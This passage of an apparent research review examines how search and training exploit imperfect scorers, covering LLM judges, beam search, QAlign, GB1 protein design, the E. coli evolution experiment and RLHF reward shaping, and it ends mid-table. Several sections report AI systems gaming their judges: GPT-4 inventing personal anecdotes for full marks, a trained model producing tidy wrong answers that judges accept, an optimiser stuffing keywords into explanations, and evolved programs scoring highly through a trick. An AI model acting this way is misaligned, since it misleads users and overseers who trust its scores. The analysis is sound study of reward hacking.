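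In one of their printed examples, GPT-3.5's third revision of an essay on leadership is identical to its second. The judge nevertheless lowered the mark for detail from 9 to 7 and for depth from 9 to 8. The longer history or randomness in the judge's answers may have caused this. Either way, a score that changes while the text stays the same has no fixed peaks, and hill climbing that accepts any higher mark will sometimes accept a revision that scored higher by chance.

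With GPT-4, the inflation was milder, and human ratings rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models from 2023 are weak evidence of a trend.

In a GPT-4 example, an essay gained marks by adding personal anecdotes that weren't in the original. The original offers general advice about happiness. The judge gave it 6 for everything except grammar and asked for personal anecdotes. The second revision described a lonely semester at college, and the third added a best friend named Lisa, a successful lawyer. The judge then gave full marks on every criterion. Two further revisions made the prose more ornate and lost a mark for detail.

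A strict hill climber would have stopped at the third revision, which had full marks, but this loop continued because it accepted every revision. The search reached the top of a bounded score, yet an applicant couldn't honestly submit the resulting essay because GPT-4 had invented the anecdotes. The human markers saw each version on its own and could hardly have known this, so even their marks are an imperfect measure of true quality.

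### The highest of several noisy scores

Beam search develops several partial solutions at once. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which a search of width k keeps k partial solutions. A language model writes k possible next steps for each, where a step is a paragraph of reasoning. The search then scores all k² candidates and keeps the best k.

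The optimizer's curse inflates the winning score even when there are only a few candidates. Suppose that a scorer rates equally good steps and its errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The larger of two errors equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average is 0 in the long run and the distance averages 1.13, so the higher of two scores is about 0.56 too high on average. The highest of four is 1.03 too high, and the highest of 16 is 1.77 too high.

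Dalal and colleagues apply this to a pool of n candidates with one right step and n − 1 wrong ones. The right step is better by Δ, and the errors have standard deviation σ. The right step has only one score, while the wrong ones have n − 1 chances of a lucky error, which raises their best score by roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest pool at which they predict that search will help:

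n = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)).

A moderately better scorer allows a much wider search. If Δ is 1.5σ, the limit is about 4 candidates, or a width of 2. If Δ is 3σ, it is about 91 candidates, or a width of 9.

The next table shows the case where σ = 1, Δ = 1.5 and a wrong step has a true quality of 0.

| Width | Candidates | Average highest score among the wrong steps | Chance that the right step scores highest | Chance of picking it at random |
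|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.85 | 70% | 25% |
| 3 | 9 | 1.42 | 53% | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.74 | 42% | 6% |

At width 4, the best wrong score averages 1.74, above the right step's average of 1.5. But picking the highest-scoring step still finds the right one nearly seven times as often as picking at random. So search can remain worthwhile well beyond the point the formula gives, where inflation outgrows the difference in quality. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is cautious, partly because the search keeps k steps rather than one.

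Under these assumptions, choosing among more candidates at a single step never lowers quality, as long as the model proposes right steps at the same rate. As in best-of-n sampling, random errors of this kind only reduce the gain, and quality can't fall unless the errors favour wrong steps.

The experiments used 5,975 questions in ten subjects, three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and two scorers. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable a model finds its own text. The other was a process reward model that estimates whether a step is correct. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

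| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

All three models gained when the process reward model guided the search, and none gained noticeably when perplexity guided it. The evidence that perplexity made two of them worse is weaker, because the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral.

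Dalal and colleagues also looked at 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly without search but wrongly with search at width 4. The wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores than the right ones. Predictable steps may often be wrong, although a search that picks from 16 candidates would tend to return better scores anyway. In 44% of the biology selections they logged, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart, so small errors often decided the choice.

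The experiments don't show at what width the process reward model would stop helping, because they went no wider than 4. That width already took about a week on one processor for each subject and random seed. The experiments also didn't measure Δ or σ for either scorer. They therefore support the general idea that a better scorer can guide a wider search, but they don't test the formula.

### Evolution towards a checklist

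*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from a search guided entirely by a language-model judge. Its system, MADE, first breaks a request into requirements that the judge can check with a yes or no. A candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets, and the search stops early if a candidate reaches the maximum of 1. MADE keeps a population of four candidates. In each of three rounds, it retains the best one, takes the top two as parents, and has a language model revise them using the judge's comments.

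On DevAI, a set of 55 software tasks with 365 requirements, MADE met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best rival system. A requirement counts only if its prerequisites are also met. Before any evolution, the best of the first four candidates met 48.5%, so the three rounds of evolution added 13.4 points. But the number of tasks with every requirement met fell from two to one.

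The full search also cost four times as much as the first generation, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test how well extra first drafts would have done for the same money. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for program searches that used hand-written scorers. For the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent drafts by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method.

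In the other three, all on a geometry problem, evolution led by 23% to 28%. Editing a good program kept raising the score there, whereas on the other tasks a long series of edits scored little higher than the best of many fresh drafts. With a different language model, evolution's lead on one of the non-geometry tasks grew to more than 50%. How high a search can climb therefore depends on the model proposing the programs as well as on the scorer.

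It is also unclear how independent MADE's final evaluation was. On two of the four benchmarks, the judge that had guided the search also gave the final scores. On one of these, which covers nine language skills, the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. Zhao and colleagues don't name the evaluator for DevAI, and they report no human checks on any benchmark.

Their figures for the rival systems are identical to those from the AI judge in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which also had three human experts assess the same programs. GPT-Pilot, the best rival, met 39.9% of the requirements according to the AI judge but only 29.0% according to the experts. That 11-point error is almost as large as the whole gain from evolution. For OpenHands, another rival, the AI judge's figure was about 2 points too low.

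Zhao and colleagues tested their judge's consistency by adding noise to the charts it marked and making its answers more random, and its marks changed little. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and a search can exploit a consistent error more easily than a random one. A checklist probably leaves less room for this than an overall mark does, because items such as whether a program saved its results in the right folder are matters of fact that impressive prose doesn't change.

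### Sampling in place of maximising

All these searches look for the highest score. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, propose drawing texts at random, with probabilities that depend on both the reward and the original language model:

probability of y ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Here p(y) is the probability that the language model would write text y, r(y) is the reward for that text, and β is a constant that controls how much the reward counts. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at the same distribution by changing the model's weights. Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, keeps the weights fixed and instead uses computation on each prompt.

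QAlign starts with an ordinary answer and repeatedly picks a random position in it. The language model rewrites everything after that position, and the method accepts the new version with probability

min(1, e^((r_new − r_old)/β) × old length / new length).

The ratio of lengths corrects for longer texts having more positions to pick from. A new version of the same length with a higher reward always replaces the old one, as in hill climbing. But with β = 0.5, a version that scores 1 point lower has a 14% chance of acceptance, so the search can leave a local peak. It never settles on a single text. It visits texts in proportion to the target probabilities, and the final answer is the one that comes up most often. For open-ended tasks, QAlign returns the text that shares the most wording with the others.

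Faria and Smith show that, if rewards roughly follow a bell curve, best-of-n approximates the same formula, but with a β that shrinks as n grows. By their approximation, β is about 0.73 standard deviations of the reward with 10 samples and 0.32 with 1,000. More computing power therefore makes best-of-n give more weight to the reward model's scores, whereas it only brings QAlign closer to a fixed distribution.

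On school mathematics problems, with a reward model trained for the task, best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a while, but its error rate then began to rise. QAlign's error rate kept falling as computing power increased. With a general-purpose reward model, best-of-n turned down sooner. After 1,024 samples per question, these were the average scores on five benchmarks:

| Method | Uses the reward model? | Average score |
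|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Yes | 53.5 |
| Majority vote weighted by reward | Yes | 59.2 |
| Plain majority vote | No | 62.3 |
| QAlign | Yes | 67.1 |

Voting may account for much of QAlign's lead over best-of-n. A plain vote among ordinary samples, with no reward model, beat best-of-n by 8.8 points, and QAlign beat that vote by another 4.8. Faria and Smith didn't test QAlign without the vote, so the benefit of its sampling alone is uncertain. But the extra 4.8 points suggest that a reward model too unreliable to maximise can still be useful.

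Sampling limits the damage from reward errors but doesn't remove it. If a wrong answer is as probable as the right one under the language model but scores 1 point higher, QAlign with β = 0.5 visits the wrong answer about 7.4 times as often as the right one. Running the method for longer brings the observed ratio closer to that value but doesn't keep increasing it.

Small errors in a scorer of partial answers can also add up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where two tokens, a and b, are equally good, but the scorer rates a partial text 1% too high whenever it ends in a. A sampler that picks tokens in proportion to these scores chooses a 50.25% of the time. This bias is too small to notice in a short text, but after 10,000 tokens the number of a's is, on average, about half a standard deviation too high.

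To fix this, their sampler sometimes deletes recent tokens and tries again, with probabilities chosen so that finished texts still come out in the right proportions. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, accuracy then doesn't get worse with length. The beam search that Dalal and colleagues tested never goes back to redo a step.

### What fluent proposals rule out

A language model that proposes whole revisions will hardly ever produce the strings of unrelated tokens that token-level search finds. QAlign also guards against them by weighing a text's reward against its probability under the language model. If β were 0.5, the gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers by 26 points would gain 52 nats of log probability from its reward. A 2,048-token text loses more than that if it is less predictable than an ordinary answer by 0.03 nats per token. Repetitive text is a possible exception, since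 a loop is easy for a language model to predict once it has started.

A climber that uses the language model only to propose changes has weaker protection against drift, because each revision only has to be plausible as a revision of the last. Many small steps can lead to a text that the model would rarely write from scratch. GPT-4's essay on happiness drifted in this way. By the fifth revision, its plain opening sentence had become one about "the grand waltz of life".

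Fluency does not protect against plausible but false text. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, and suppressed its step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The accepted wrong answers became shorter on average and looked tidy, but their arithmetic was wrong. A judge from another model family, which had no part in the training, accepted 92% of the wrong answers, up from 76%. Best-of-n selection on code and competition mathematics produced the same problem without training.

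Fluent padding can also raise a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that revised a defect-finding system's instructions. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the optimiser told the system to open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

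A proposer can exploit even a scorer that isn't learned. On a task that involved scheduling 300 transactions, Oved and colleagues found that the top program scheduled only three of them and scored five times as high as the baseline. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs in the evolved population all used this trick. The audit found no exploits on two other tasks, where the scorers checked the output properly.

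The number of convincing errors a search can find depends partly on how often the proposer is wrong. Zhou points out that a judge's pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step, it got about 84% of the problems right before training, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 points. Telling the judge to work out its own answer before using the one it was marking also helped, cutting its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. This works only where the judge can solve the problem itself, and it wouldn't have exposed Lisa the lawyer.

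## Learned and real fitness in the GB1 protein and in bacteria

A laboratory can make a protein and measure whether it works, whereas nobody can measure exactly how good an essay is. Protein designers train networks on measurements of mutated proteins, search for sequences that the networks score highly, and then make the proteins with the best scores. Their experiments can show where a search on a network's estimate of fitness ends and how good the result really is. A long experiment with bacteria shows how long a climb on real fitness can last. If the popular view is right, the bacteria should have run out of improvements and a search on a network should not.

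### Half a million versions of one protein

GB1 is a piece of a protein from *Streptococcus* bacteria, 56 amino acids long. It folds up and binds to immunoglobulin G (IgG), an antibody found in mammals. There are more than 10^70 possible chains of that length, but each has only 1,064 neighbours, because each of the 56 positions could hold 19 other amino acids. An earlier experiment had measured binding for nearly every version of GB1 with one or two mutations, about 536,000 in total.

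In *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* (2021), Gelman, Fahlberg and colleagues trained four kinds of model on these measurements. A linear model adds up a fixed value for each amino acid at each position. A fully connected network can also represent interactions between positions. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors along the whole chain, so what it learns in one place affects its predictions elsewhere. A graph network also shares its detectors between positions, but it groups positions that are close together in the folded protein.

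They then used hill climbing, restarted many times from random points, to maximize the lowest of the four predictions. They made five designs, which differed from natural GB1 by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations. By their estimate, the 10-mutation design bound IgG at least 20 times as strongly as the natural protein. Its predicted score was more than double that of the ten best single mutations combined, so the climb had found interactions between mutations as well as good single changes. The other four designs were insoluble, and nobody could measure their binding. Rosetta, a program that models protein structures from physical principles, showed no obvious reason for these failures.

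In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) made and tested 1,968 designs, because one design per distance can't show how quickly success declines with distance. The journal version, Freschlin, Fahlberg and colleagues (2024), appeared in *Nature Communications* under the same title.

### One hundred networks that agree near the data

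Before searching, Fahlberg and colleagues trained 100 convolutional networks on the same measurements with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights. The networks agreed closely within two mutations of natural GB1. Their predictions spread out along a path leading further away, and some became so extreme that Fahlberg and colleagues thought them unlikely to be valid. The outputs of ReLU networks grow in a straight line beyond their data, which could produce such values. Each network's score still has a maximum, but it may be far above any binding strength a real protein could have.

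All 100 networks fit the measurements, so the measurements can't show which networks to trust for sequences far from the measured ones. Fahlberg and colleagues combined the networks into two scorers, a technique that developers also use with language reward models. One scorer returns the median of the 100 predictions. The other is more cautious and returns the 5th percentile, so about 95 networks predict something higher. If 60 networks give a sequence a score of 10 and the other 40 give it −5, the median is 10 but the cautious score is −5. A search on the cautious score can therefore succeed only where nearly all the networks predict a high score.

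The study compared eight scorers: the linear model, the fully connected network, three convolutional networks with different starting weights, the graph network and the two ensembles. For each scorer, the researchers used simulated annealing, a form of local search, to look for high-scoring sequences with exactly 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 mutations. Each step undid one or more mutations and made the same number of new ones elsewhere. As in QAlign, the search always accepted a higher score and accepted a lower one with a probability that shrank with the size of the loss. But the constant β, here called the temperature, fell during the search. At the starting temperature of 1,000, the search had a 99.9% chance of accepting a loss of 1 point. At the final temperature of 0.00001, it had practically no chance of accepting one, so every run ended as a hill climb.

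Each run had a fixed number of mutations, so a design with 20 may have had a better-scoring neighbour with 19 or 21 that the run couldn't move to. The study therefore can't show where an unrestricted climb from natural GB1 would stop, but it can show how many separate high points each scorer has at a given number of mutations, and whether the proteins found there work.

### Peaks that depend on the architecture

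Fahlberg and colleagues ran the search 500 times for each scorer and distance, and wanted 41 distinct designs from each set of runs. There are about 9 trillion versions of GB1 with five mutations, yet with the linear model and the fully connected network, the 500 runs ended at fewer than 41 different sequences. The researchers had to shorten these runs from 50,000 steps to 10,000 to get enough variety. The two ensembles also ended at too few different sequences at five mutations, as did the linear and fully connected models at ten.

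The linear model had to give this result, because an additive score has only one peak, barring ties. The fully connected network could have represented a more complicated landscape, but its designs occupied much the same region as the linear model's and also varied little. Designs from both models tended to have the same mutations at the same few positions, and each of these mutations was beneficial by itself.

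The graph network's designs were by far the most varied and lay in every direction from the natural protein. Fahlberg and colleagues conclude that its runs had stopped at many different local peaks. The three convolutional networks also gave varied designs, which differed between networks even though only the networks' random starting weights were different.

Separate runs can end at different designs even if the landscape doesn't have many peaks. They may stop at different places on the same nearly flat plateau, or end before they have finished climbing. The study doesn't report checking each design against its neighbours, which would have taken little compute, since a five-mutation design has only about 5,000 neighbours that differ by swapping one mutation for another. But the contrast between the scorers is hard to explain without a real difference in ruggedness, because they were all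 trained on the same measurements of the same protein and the search was the same.

The peaks in a learned landscape can therefore come from the network's architecture and random starting weights as well as from the protein. A search can get stuck on the graph network without any physical obstacle, or climb smoothly on the linear model even if the protein isn't simple. The median prediction of 100 convolutional networks behaved more like the simple models at short distances, presumably because many of the individual networks' bumps cancelled out. At longer distances, the ensembles' designs resembled those of single convolutional networks.

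### Designs that fold but do not bind

Fahlberg and colleagues tested the designs by putting the gene for each one into yeast cells, which can then carry the protein on their surface. One fluorescent label shows whether the protein is on the surface, and another shows whether IgG has bound to it. A machine sorts the cells into groups by their fluorescence, and sequencing each group shows which designs it contains.

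The search worked well near the data. Nearly all the designs with five or ten mutations from the linear and fully connected models bound IgG better than natural GB1, and the ensembles did about as well. Individual convolutional networks and the graph network produced some working designs with ten mutations, but few that beat the natural protein. Beyond ten mutations, most designs from every scorer failed to bind. The cautious ensemble did best overall and produced a few designs with 20 mutations that bound, though the one the researchers examined most closely bound much more weakly than natural GB1.

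Judging the models by their accuracy on existing measurements would have led to a different winner. Another dataset covers nearly every combination of amino acids at four positions that interact strongly. When Fahlberg and colleagues used each model to pick out the best 100 of 121,174 versions with four mutations, the graph network found the most, regardless of how many picks were allowed. Yet its designs with five and ten mutations were worse than those of the linear model, which had ranked the four-position versions least accurately. Picking from a fixed list tests a model only on sequences already chosen, but a search seeks out the sequences that the model scores highest, including any it overestimates.

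Climbing the linear model can lead to a protein that doesn't work. The model's training data contain at most two mutations at a time. Suppose that each of 20 mutations improves binding a little but uses up a tenth of the protein's spare stability. Any one or two of them look purely beneficial in the data, so the model adds up all 20 gains. The real protein improves until about the tenth mutation and then unfolds. A climber would meet no obstacle before the model's single peak, where every position has its best-rated amino acid. If the model rates some mutation as an improvement at 20 or more positions, that peak lies in the region where most designs don't work.

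Designs far from natural GB1 failed in different ways depending on the model. Those from the linear and fully connected models mostly didn't reach the yeast surface, which suggests they never folded properly. Many designs from the convolutional networks, and especially from the graph network, did reach the surface even with 50 of their 56 amino acids changed, but they no longer bound IgG. In a follow-up test of ten such designs with 40 or 50 mutations, nine were at least as abundant on the surface as natural GB1. One with 40 mutations was more than twice as abundant, and its predicted shape was a bundle of helices quite unlike the original.

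Fahlberg and colleagues trace this to the training data. Most of GB1's amino acids hold its structure together and relatively few touch the antibody, so mutations that stop the protein from binding usually do so by stopping it from folding. A network can therefore predict the binding measurements well by learning general signs of a stable fold. But a search that pushes the network's score far enough can arrive at a protein that folds well and has lost its binding site. The proxy-specific direction has a plausible physical meaning here, because the score partly measures stability.

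However, reaching the yeast cell's surface is only indirect evidence that a protein folds. Yeast has an enzyme that cuts proteins at certain pairs of amino acids, mainly when the protein is unfolded. The linear and fully connected models put such pairs into their designs more often, and designs with 20 or more mutations were less likely to reach the surface if they contained one. Part of the difference between the models may therefore reflect cutting by this enzyme.

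The binding measured in the training experiment was itself a proxy, and even the successful designs improved on it more than on the usual measure of binding strength. In closer tests, several designs gave a much larger binding signal than natural GB1, but the concentration of IgG needed for half the maximum signal was not significantly different. Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that the designs released the antibody more slowly, and that the training experiment had rewarded this.

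### How far a search can go on other proteins

The limit of about ten mutations doesn't hold for every protein. *Lighting up protein design* (Kudla and Plech, 2022) describes a project by Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues on green fluorescent proteins, which come from marine animals and glow under the right light. They trained a network on tens of thousands of versions with an average of three to four mutations, and some of its working designs were up to 48 mutations from the nearest natural protein. These proteins are about four times as long as GB1, so 48 mutations change a much smaller share of the chain than they would in GB1.

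Success also varied between proteins, perhaps unexpectedly. The network did best with a protein that typically stopped glowing after three or four mutations, and worse with two that could usually withstand seven or eight. Kudla and Plech attribute this to the sensitive protein's sharp peak and many interactions between mutations, which made the measurements more informative about what the protein needs to glow. A rugged landscape may make climbing harder, but it can also help a network learn where fitness drops.

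A newer laboratory test used far less data. In *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering*, Gelman, Johnson and colleagues (2025) first trained a transformer to predict the results of physical simulations for about 20 million versions of a fluorescent protein. They then trained it further on 64 laboratory measurements and used simulated annealing to find 20 designs, each with five or ten mutations. Sixteen of the designs glowed with at least a tenth of the natural protein's brightness, compared with one of 20 random versions made under the same rules.

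The ten designs limited to mutations found in the 64 measured versions all worked. Of the designs limited to unseen mutations, four of the five with five mutations worked, and two of the five with ten. None of the 20 was brighter than the natural protein. A search can therefore go ten mutations and still produce working proteins without finding an improvement.

The same paper gives a reason why GB1 may be unusually easy to improve. Gelman and colleagues trained several kinds of model only on versions worse than the natural protein, then had them rank the better ones. On most datasets, the correlation between predicted and measured rank was below 0.3, but on GB1 every model trained on the measurements reached at least 0.55. They suggest that the ways to break a protein differ from the ways to improve it. If so, a model trained mostly on broken proteins may predict harmful changes well and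 still be poor at identifying improvements.

### Sixty thousand generations without a ceiling

The long-term evolution experiment is the best test of whether real fitness soon runs out of uphill steps, as the popular view also assumes. Richard Lenski and colleagues have grown twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks with a small amount of glucose. Every day they move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the next transfer. The researchers keep conditions as constant as they can and freeze samples so that later generations can compete against their ancestors.

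The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, each of which could change to any of three others. A bacterium therefore has nearly 14 million neighbours that differ by one letter, which is comparable to the 20 million neighbours of a 200-token text. Larger changes, such as deletions and insertions, add many more.

In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two formulas for fitness over the first 50,000 generations. Fitness here is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of the ancestor when both compete in the same flask. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fits as

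w = 1 + 0.7007 t / (t + 4,431) for a curve with an upper limit,

w = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.0950 for a power law without one,

where w is average fitness and t is the number of generations. The first curve levels off at 1.70. Under the power law, each doubling of time eventually raises fitness by about 7%, and the rise never ends. It is very slow, though. The formula gives a fitness of 2 after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years at the experiment's pace, and a fitness of 3 after about 20 million generations.

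Both curves fitted well, but the power law fitted much better. When Wiser and colleagues fitted the curves only to early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted the later measurements, and the curve with a limit underestimated them.

Lenski and colleagues then tested both formulas on new measurements up to generation 60,000. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations. The other three no longer suited the standard test, in one case because the bacteria had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, another ingredient of the medium. The predicted and measured gains were as follows:

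| Generations | Curve with a limit | Power law | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Average fitness rose in all nine populations in both periods. If anything, the power law underestimated the improvement, although the gap was only marginally significant.

One population may be close to a peak, or at least in a poor region of the fitness landscape. Its fitness was at least 4% below that of every other population, and it gained only 0.2% in the last 10,000 generations, too little to distinguish from no change. If the same diminishing returns applied to every population, the least fit one should have had the most room to improve, so Lenski and colleagues infer that it had become stuck in some sense. They conjecture that the cause was its unusually large number of insertions from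 a mobile piece of DNA, which tend to disrupt genes more than single-letter changes do.

A continuing rise could also be an artefact of how researchers define fitness. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) used simulations to show that fitness per generation can keep rising after fitness per daily cycle has levelled off. This can happen if the evolving bacteria produce less biomass from the same food, because the ancestor then goes through fewer generations in each competition. Fink and Manhart also calculated the fitness of the real populations both ways and found the same long-term trend. However, the ranking of the populations changed at almost every time point, so it is less certain which population is fittest than that fitness rose overall.

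### What the power law leaves open

Fitness may still have a maximum even though the power law has no upper limit, because there are finitely many genomes of any fixed length, just as there are finitely many texts. The power law describes 60,000 generations, which isn't enough to establish what would happen after 60 million.

We also can't tell from the curve how rugged the landscape is. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) examined the same experiment and found that a slowing rise in fitness barely distinguishes between rival models, including some in which mutations don't interact. The bacteria could therefore be climbing a single enormous hill, finding the large improvements early and the small ones later.

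Wiser and colleagues' explanation combines two effects. Bacteria with different useful mutations compete, so some improvements are lost, and a useful mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already fit. These diminishing returns need not make a useful mutation harmful, so they can slow a climb for a very long time without ever creating a local peak. The first five mutations that spread through one of the populations are consistent with this explanation, because their measured combinations form a landscape that is smooth compared with those in other studies.

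The contrast that the popular view predicts doesn't appear in these cases. The bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations, while searches on the linear model kept ending at the same few sequences. The bacteria search less thoroughly, because a computer can test every neighbour of a GB1 sequence, whereas bacteria have to wait for the right mutation to occur and spread. But their progress, though slow, evidently hadn't been stopped by physical constraints.

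### Peaks that no climber can reach in time

A climb may also take very long because the landscape makes the route long. In a 2019 paper in *Genetics*, described in the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, Artem Kaznatcheev argues that interactions between genes can make fitness peaks hard to find. On some landscapes, no evolutionary process can find a peak in any feasible time, even though one exists.

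A small example shows how an uphill route can become so long. Take three genes, each of which can be 0 or 1, and give the eight combinations the following scores:

| 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each combination differs from the next by one gene, so 100 is the only peak. A climber that starts at 000 and always takes the smallest improvement visits all eight combinations. Adding a fourth gene in the same way doubles the number of combinations and lengthens the longest climb from 7 steps to 15. With 56 genes, the longest climb has about 7 × 10^16 steps. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) traces this doubling to a construction by Klee and Minty that many later proofs have imitated.

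In this example, a climber that takes the largest improvement goes from 000 to 100 in a single step. Surprisingly, more sensible climbers are also slow on some landscapes. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review, describes single-peaked landscapes built by Matoušek and Szabó on which a climber that picks uphill steps at random needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes. Kaznatcheev constructed others on which a climber that always takes the best step is slow. Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) gives an earlier form of the argument, in which the random climber takes a long route even though every starting point has a route with fewer steps than there are genes.

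The broadest claim covers every possible process, including those that sometimes go downhill. It uses a class of problems called PLS (polynomial local search), where the task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour, and it is quick to check whether a given candidate qualifies. Kaznatcheev proves that finding a local peak in Kauffman's NK model is as hard as any problem in PLS once each part of the score depends on three positions. Computer scientists generally assume that some PLS problems cannot be solved in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. If so, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a local peak on every landscape of this kind. Even without that assumption, the proof shows that some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a local peak is exponentially long.

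These are worst cases, and simple patterns of interaction rule them out. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) proves that if the sign-changing interactions between genes form a tree, with no closed loops, then every uphill climb is short. But climbs can be exponentially long even when interactions are sparse. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) finds such climbs in networks of interactions only slightly more complicated than a chain. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues reach a related result in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014). In their model of evolving populations, adaptation can take exponentially long even when selection favors changes in the right direction over a broad region.

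Nobody has shown that real genomes have such landscapes, and the review calls for work on whether the problem matters in nature. The bacteria's long climb doesn't settle the question, because we would expect it both in Kaznatcheev's maze and on a smooth hill with diminishing returns, though the first few mutations look more like the hill.

The argument also applies to learned scorers, because a neural network can easily compute an NK score, which is a sum of small lookup tables. A network can therefore have the same hard landscape, but it is unknown whether training ever produces one. If it does, a search could keep raising the score for as long as anyone would run it, even though the score is bounded and every climb eventually ends at a peak.

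### Selection acts on fitness itself

Whether or not it reaches a peak, a search on a network maximises U = V + X, and the error X can grow unnoticed until a laboratory makes the protein. Bacteria in the flasks spread because they leave more descendants. Luck can help a poor mutant or eliminate a good one, but there is no scorer with a consistent error for the population to exploit. The longer climb of the bacteria is therefore a climb in V, whereas a search on a GB1 network can keep increasing U after binding has disappeared.

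This holds only if the goal is fitness itself. Selection in the experiment favours whichever bacteria leave the most descendants under a daily cycle of glucose and dilution, and those bacteria may be of no use to anyone outside the laboratory. As the populations evolved, for instance, the density of cells in their cultures fell, so growth rate would have been a poor proxy for someone who wanted as many bacteria as possible from each flask. Protein engineers have an adage, quoted by Fahlberg and colleagues, that "you get what you screen for", and they face the same problem when they replace the network with laboratory selection.

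## Capping or saturating the score

Many searches cause damage only once the score gets very high, so an obvious remedy is to stop rewarding increases above some level. A hard clip replaces the score r with min(r, c), so every output that scores above the ceiling c counts as scoring exactly c. Saturation instead lets the score keep rising but gradually levels it out. A network with a final normalisation already has a maximum score, but it is usually far above the scores at which the damage starts.

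### A score that levels out

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a paper they have since revised, propose two principles for reinforcement learning. The reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level out gradually. Their method, Preference As Reward, follows both:

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref).

Here r is the reward model's score for a new answer, and r_ref is its score for a reference answer that the language model wrote before this training began. The difference between them therefore starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. By default the method averages over ten reference answers, but using only one worked about as well.

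Using sigmoid(r) without subtracting the reference worked much worse. A likely reason is that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. If ordinary answers to one prompt score 8, sigmoid(r) is almost flat there from the start. Subtracting r_ref cancels this offset.

The formula is also the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward is a predicted preference. A reward of 0.8 means the reward model predicts that a judge would prefer the new answer to the reference 80% of the time. The ceiling of 1 corresponds to the judge preferring the new answer every time.

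Bounding the reward is meant to keep training stable under PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and makes answers more likely if they do better than the critic predicted. Very large rewards are hard to predict and can cause erratic updates. Fu and colleagues prove that with their method the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. Their experiments use γ = 1, which makes this limit infinite. But the variance still can't exceed 1/4, because the sigmoid reward arrives only at the last token and is always between 0 and 1.

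One version of the paper also states that, of all smooth rising functions with values between 0 and 1, the sigmoid gives the least variable policy updates. This can't be right as stated, because dividing the sigmoid by 100 gives another such function, whose updates have one ten-thousandth of the variance. The case for the sigmoid in particular therefore rests on the experiments.

### Win rates after one epoch

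In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public set of preference comparisons. They trained a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly, then ran PPO against it for one epoch (a single pass through the prompts). Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the resulting answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark. These are the win rates after an adjustment for length, since judges tend to favour long answers:

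| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
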